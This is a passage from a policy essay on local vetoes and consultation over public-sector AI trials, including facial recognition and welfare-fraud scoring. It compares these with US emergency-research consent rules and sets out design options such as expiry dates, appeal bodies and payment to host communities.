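In their model, a fee for copying could also remove the advantage of waiting. Suppose any city that copies a successful trial must pay the host £100,000. A city that waits has a 50% chance of paying, so the fee costs it £50,000 on average, which exactly cancels its advantage. With a slightly higher fee, the city would prefer to run its own trial. Since cities do not usually charge each other for lessons, a national government would probably have to pay the hosts. It could pay only hosts that publish their error figures, as the Home Office made its South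 Wales grant conditional on an independent evaluation.

The payment would have to go to a suitable mix of places. A flat grant would appeal most to cities that need the money, so it might move trials towards poorer residents.

Recognition can also encourage trials. In Callander and Harstad's model, districts may experiment more if they expect the central government to later impose one policy on everybody, because each wants its own policy to be chosen. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) gives the example of Massachusetts, whose health insurance reform influenced the later federal one. But the Chinese evidence suggests that politicians who compete for national recognition put extra money into their trials, which makes the results less reliable.

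### Which effect is visible so far

A shortage of trials does not seem to be the main problem with AI in public services. US councils with surveillance ordinances have approved almost everything the police requested, and the Metropolitan Police, Baltimore and New York all found places to run their trials. Formal vetoes are still too rare to have biased the evidence much.

Poor measurement is a more immediate problem, and local powers have done little to solve it. The legal scholars Wiseman and Owen studied policy experiments in US farming, natural resources, education and welfare, and found that federal agencies had designed and largely run the rigorous ones. London's police trials suffered from the lack of a national body to do this. Fussey and Murray say the absence of national leadership left police evaluation teams to do the science and work out the policy at the same time.

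The evidence that objections improve trials is weak and comes mainly from Baltimore, where the improvement may instead have come from a funder's willingness to pay for outside evaluators. The evidence for site-selection bias is much stronger, drawing on over a hundred randomised trials in one study and hundreds of policy experiments in another, but applying it to vetoes over AI is an inference. Objections seem to have made trials somewhat more open, with little sign so far that they have made the results less representative. Results could become less representative if many more communities gained a veto, particularly if those with the most to fear from a system were the ones that used it.

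A right to object would also make it harder to carry out Green's proposal that agencies justify an algorithm with evidence before adopting it. An agency would need evidence from the kinds of places that had refused to supply it. If it relied on results from willing places, it could formally meet the requirement without knowing how the system would affect people elsewhere.

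## Should communities be able to block trials, or only set conditions?

Communities probably need some power to refuse a trial, because agencies can otherwise ignore them. But a veto that needs no reasons and allows no appeal would let one place burden people who had no vote there. US medical researchers have worked under a compromise since 1996. In some emergency trials, they may treat patients who cannot consent, as long as they first consult the community, which cannot veto the trial.

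### Who wants a veto

The ACLU's model bill would require an elected council to approve each surveillance tool. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition would rather abolish such tools than review them. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, and require "the public or a democratically accountable body" to approve the rest.

Green would give residents a veto over a city's algorithms through their council, by copying the ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the council can reject a department's proposal. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a version of notice and comment, the US procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. This is closer to consultation, because courts can check whether the agency took the comments seriously but the public cannot refuse.

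*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis based on work with Montreal residents, treats participation as a form of power. It combines outright prohibitions with contract clauses that make a city periodically reconsider a system or let its use expire.

Police and national governments mostly prefer consultation to a local veto. The Metropolitan Police speak to local groups but kept using facial recognition in Newham after the council voted against it. The Home Office's planned law would not give councils a veto. Police who already work under a veto, as in Davis, California, do not always find it a great burden.

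Vendors' positions seem to depend on what they would lose from a local refusal. The trade association techUK wants local decisions to follow national guidelines. Waymo sought support from London, whose consent it legally needs, but turned down a request from the Austin school district, which could not legally block it. The two cases are not quite equivalent, since seeking London's support required little of Waymo, while the Austin request would have interrupted its service.

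### The case for a veto

The moral argument depends on who bears the risk. A wrongly flagged benefit claimant may have to produce months of bank statements, while most of those who gain from the trial's findings live elsewhere. It seems unfair to impose this risk on her without her agreement, or at least that of her representatives.

A community's approval cannot replace an individual's consent. If the council votes 8 to 7 for a trial, the residents who opposed it have still not consented. If the council refuses, by contrast, nobody takes part without agreeing. This argument supports requiring community approval for a trial, but not treating that approval as enough to remove other protections.

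Opponents of a veto can reply that blocking a trial also imposes a risk. If a community refuses facial recognition cameras, a woman whose attacker is on a police watchlist bears a risk she did not agree to. This argument gets stronger as the evidence for a system improves. It is weakest for a first trial, when nobody knows whether the system works and she would lose only a few months' use of it.

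A second argument for letting councils block trials is that they may find it very hard to remove a system once an agency has installed equipment and trained staff. San Diego's council withdrew approval for its streetlight cameras by 5 votes to 2, and the cameras would probably have stayed if one fewer member had voted against them. If approval had expired automatically, supporters would have needed five votes to renew it. An expiry date would deal with much of this problem without letting the council block the first trial.

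The best argument for a veto is that agencies can ignore people who cannot refuse. In Green's example from the drafting of the EU's AI Act, a coalition of 62 civil society organisations could make its case but had little power over the result. It asked for bans on several uses of AI, but the European Commission's proposal allowed most of those uses and classed them as high-risk.

Advice can still be useful, but consultation seems better at changing a trial's details than at stopping it. Amsterdam's claimants got variables removed from Smart Check, but did not get the project ended, as they had asked.

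### The case against a veto

A community that blocks a trial can deprive everyone else of knowledge and benefits. Suppose a road-safety system would prevent 120 serious injuries a year if the whole country adopted it, but one city's refusal delays the trial, and therefore adoption, by six months. The delay would result in 60 serious injuries that the system would have prevented, nearly all of them outside that city. If another city hosts the trial after only a month's delay, the number falls to 10. This argument against letting communities block trials is therefore strongest when only one place can host the trial, and quite weak for a product that works much the same way anywhere.

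The calculation also assumes that the system works, which the trial is meant to test. If the chance that it works is only 50%, the expected loss is half as large, before counting any harm a faulty system might do.

A harder objection to answer is that well-organised areas may use a veto while weaker ones host the trials, which is unfair and can distort the results through site-selection bias. But well-organised areas already have an advantage without a veto, through their lawyers, contacts and high voter turnout. A formal right could help a poor area more than a rich one if using it takes only a council vote instead of a long campaign. It would help much less if refusing meant giving up a grant the area badly needed.

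Some people object that a majority may approve a trial that mainly harms a minority, as could easily happen in a council vote on a benefit-fraud score. This is a good reason not to treat a council's approval as sufficient, but it doesn't justify removing the council's power to refuse, since a minority without its own veto is no safer when a national agency decides. Giving claimants a separate veto would protect them better, but a small panel could then block a trial that many other claimants wanted.

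Opponents also argue that people's rights should not depend on their address. If scanning faces in a crowd violates a basic right, it does so in every city, whatever the local council thinks. But any pilot already treats people differently by place, because only some towns have the cameras. A veto gives residents some say over which towns those are. The objection is much stronger when local votes would settle basic rights than when they would decide whether a lawful trial takes place in a particular town.

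### Emergency trials on patients who cannot consent

Patients in cardiac arrest cannot give informed consent. US rules allow researchers to enrol them without it under strict conditions, set out in the federal regulation *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (eCFR). The patient's life must be in danger, and existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory. The trial must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit, and it must be impracticable to carry out if researchers had to get everyone's consent.

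Few AI trials in public services could meet these conditions. A passer-by whose face the police scan is not in a life-threatening situation and does not directly benefit from the scan. Smart Check would not have qualified either, because a fraud investigation is not emergency treatment.

An institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people, decides whether the medical trial meets the conditions, and can approve it, require changes or refuse it. Under the general rules in the eCFR, the board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution.

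Before the trial starts, the researchers or the board must consult representatives of the community where the trial takes place and the community its patients will come from. Researchers must also publicise the plan, its risks and its expected benefits, and publish the results afterwards, including the patients' demographic make-up. An independent committee monitors the data. If time allows, researchers must try to reach a relative, who can object to the patient's participation.

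The FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), guidance from the US drug regulator, states that consulting a community is not the same as obtaining "community consent". A review board may approve a trial over local objections, but should record why. It may also exclude a group that objects, such as a religious sect, from the trial, or keep the trial out of a community that objects strenuously. Telling elected officials about the trial is not adequate consultation, and a poorly attended meeting does not prove that nobody objects.

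The community therefore cannot block a trial, but the board that hears its views can. Newham's residents had no such board, because the police both consulted them and decided whether to deploy the cameras.

If a board refuses an emergency trial, it must give its reasons in writing. The sponsor must then pass them to the FDA, to its researchers on the same or a substantially equivalent trial, and to any other board asked to review one. A refused trial can still move to another hospital, but that hospital's board will know why the first one refused. San Francisco's departments must summarise other governments' experience with a tool, but this duty does not clearly cover places that refused it.

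### What medical consultation achieves

Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019), in *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, collected surveys of 42,448 people conducted for 27 emergency trials. Of those asked, 86.5% would accept the trial in their community and 73% would take part themselves, but only 58.4% approved in principle of enrolling people without consent. The FDA has never set a level of approval that a trial must reach.

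These figures suggest that a majority vote would have blocked few of the trials, although an average can hide unpopular ones. They also show that support depends on how the question is worded. *Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research*, a review of earlier studies, describes a consultation on a trial of seizure treatments in which 35.4% supported the concept of enrolment without consent, but 51% were willing to take part. A council that used a survey to justify a facial recognition trial could probably get very different answers by asking about "this pilot" than by asking about scanning people without their agreement.

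The surveys also missed many of the people most likely to end up in a trial. At US sites, Black people made up 16.7% of those surveyed but 29.3% of the patients enrolled, where data on race were available. Overall, men were 42.9% of those surveyed and 65.6% of patients. The racial difference matters because, in Feldman and colleagues' model, a group with 10 percentage points more Black respondents had 30% lower odds of approving of the exception in principle. That would reduce approval from 58.4% to about 50%. A survey that underrepresents likely patients could therefore produce a misleading majority, although the data describe groups and cannot show how any individual voted.

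*Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for a trial comparing two common sedatives given before doctors insert a breathing tube. Researchers at six hospitals surveyed 789 patients and relatives in waiting rooms and held nine town halls and nine small discussion groups. In response to participants' comments, the researchers changed patient documents, their explanation of the trial and staff training. People who did not want to take part could ask for a medical bracelet.

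Each site spent about 139 staff hours and $18,822. If all six spent that much, the cost was roughly $48 per patient for 2,365 patients, not counting the coordinating centre's work. Time may be a bigger obstacle for public services. The first hospital's consultation took 12 months, longer than many AI pilots last, though much of it took place during the pandemic.

Both studies cover trials that went ahead, so neither can show how often a community's objections stopped one. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, an older review, noted that regulators had not clearly defined the purpose of consultation and that researchers had trouble carrying it out. The FDA's later guidance sets out goals for consultation but does not require anyone to measure whether it achieves them.

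*The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* argues that researchers who seek to waive consent outside emergencies should also consult the community by default, because they cannot know in advance what it will accept. It concedes that some researchers will consult only for show, but argues that consultation is still worth keeping. Critics of surveillance ordinances similarly complain that official approval can be for show, but they conclude that it is not worth keeping.

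### Why welfare experiments escape this review

US rules are much looser for experiments on public benefits. In the 1970s Georgia tested charging patients part of the cost of their care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Recipients sued, and in *Crane v. Mathews* (1976) a federal court halted the project until a review board had examined it. The court found that the rules then in force required the review, but did not find that the charges put anyone at risk.

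In 1983 the Department of Health and Human Services removed that requirement for most such projects. HHS's *Exemption of Certain Research and Demonstration Projects* (1983) argued that state and federal officials already reviewed the projects, that the projects resembled the ordinary running of a benefit programme, and that medical ethics boards had the wrong expertise. Most of the roughly 50 public comments came from groups representing people whose benefits might be affected, and most opposed the change.

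A presidential commission on research ethics also objected. It agreed that requiring consent could ruin an experiment on benefits, because people who expected to lose money would refuse. But it wanted an independent board, not the officials running the programme, to decide when to waive consent. It proposed keeping board review for experiments that reduced someone's benefits. HHS rejected this because many, "if not most", of the projects could fit that description, but it promised to require written consent if it found that a project endangered participants.

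Oddly, researchers who want to give a dying patient a promising drug without consent must consult the community and satisfy an independent board, but an agency testing a cut in benefits usually has to do neither. Under the current exemption in the eCFR, a federal department only has to put the project on a public list before it begins. The government added the list for transparency, according to *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, and it only gives the public notice.

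A federal trial of welfare-fraud software might qualify for the exemption, though older HHS guidance excluded projects that seriously intruded on participants' privacy. A city's own pilot would often fall outside the research rules, because they apply mainly to federally supported work meant to produce general knowledge. The rules also don't cover data that a criminal justice agency collects under legal authority solely to investigate crime. An agency that designs a trial to produce general knowledge can therefore face more scrutiny than one that tests a product on the public without that aim.

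### Comparing the designs

| Design | Problem it solves | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pure veto | Agencies can ignore objections | One place can impose costs on others without explaining why |
| Veto with reasons and a deadline | Unexplained refusals and endless delay | The reasons may be poor, and a short deadline favours well-staffed companies |
| Approval that expires | Installed systems are hard to remove | The first trial can still harm people |
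| Review that grows with risk | Harmless tools use up scarce staff time | Whoever rates the risk decides which trials get proper scrutiny |
| National floor of banned uses | Basic rights depend on address or on a local majority | Communities still need a say over the uses that remain legal |
| Payment to host communities | Places wait for others to take the risk | Poor places may accept risks because they need the money |
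| Appeal to a higher body | One place can block a trial that everyone needs | The higher body may overrule every refusal |

Any deadline for a council's decision needs a rule for what happens if the council doesn't respond. Britain's rule on driverless taxis treats six weeks of silence as consent, which gives companies a reason to apply when the council is busy. Treating silence as refusal would let a council block a trial without a vote. Sending the case to a higher body after the deadline would avoid both problems, if that body had time to consider it. The medical rules are also a useful model, because an ordinary review board that refuses a study must give reasons and let the researchers respond.

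An expiry date works best if the council receives the results before it has to vote. A six-month pilot might expire on 30 June, with error figures due by 31 May. If the agency misses the May deadline, the council can let the permission lapse without having to prove the system is unsafe. Without that deadline, renewal could become as routine as the near-empty annual reports in San Francisco.

San José's risk tiers resemble those in medicine, where the FDA expects more consultation about a new treatment tested against a placebo than about a well-understood product. Review boards must also usually re-examine riskier studies at least once a year. The 1983 exemption shows the problem with sorting trials by subject instead of risk, because it treated a new claim form and a cut in benefits as the same kind of project.

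A national minimum standard protects people only if local governments can add to it. For example, a national law could ban live facial recognition in schools and let cities restrict it elsewhere. If the law instead stopped cities from adding restrictions, residents might lose protection overall.

Payment could compensate a community for producing knowledge that others use, but it may also change how people see the request. In 1993, economists asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste store in their community, and 51% said yes. When they added an offer of compensation, support fell to 25%. Some residents apparently saw hosting the store as a civic duty until they were offered money. Paying people for their time is less likely to have this effect. In the sedative trial, patients, relatives and clinicians served as paid experts in discussion groups, and their pay did not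 depend on whether they supported the trial.

If a higher authority can overrule a local veto, the veto may only delay a project. US law let Nevada object to a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, and the governor did so in April 2002. Congress overruled him about three months later. The store never opened, partly because Nevada's politicians kept fighting it and a later administration abandoned the project. A small town without its own senators could not count on the same outcome.

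To keep a veto meaningful, the appeal body could uphold the refusal unless the agency showed that it could neither run the trial in a willing place nor run it without affecting real people. Amsterdam would probably have failed that test, since it could have run Smart Check on old applications. British Transport Police would have a better argument for testing cameras in stations, because no other force polices the stations. It would still have to explain why it could not learn what it needed by recording matches without stopping anyone.
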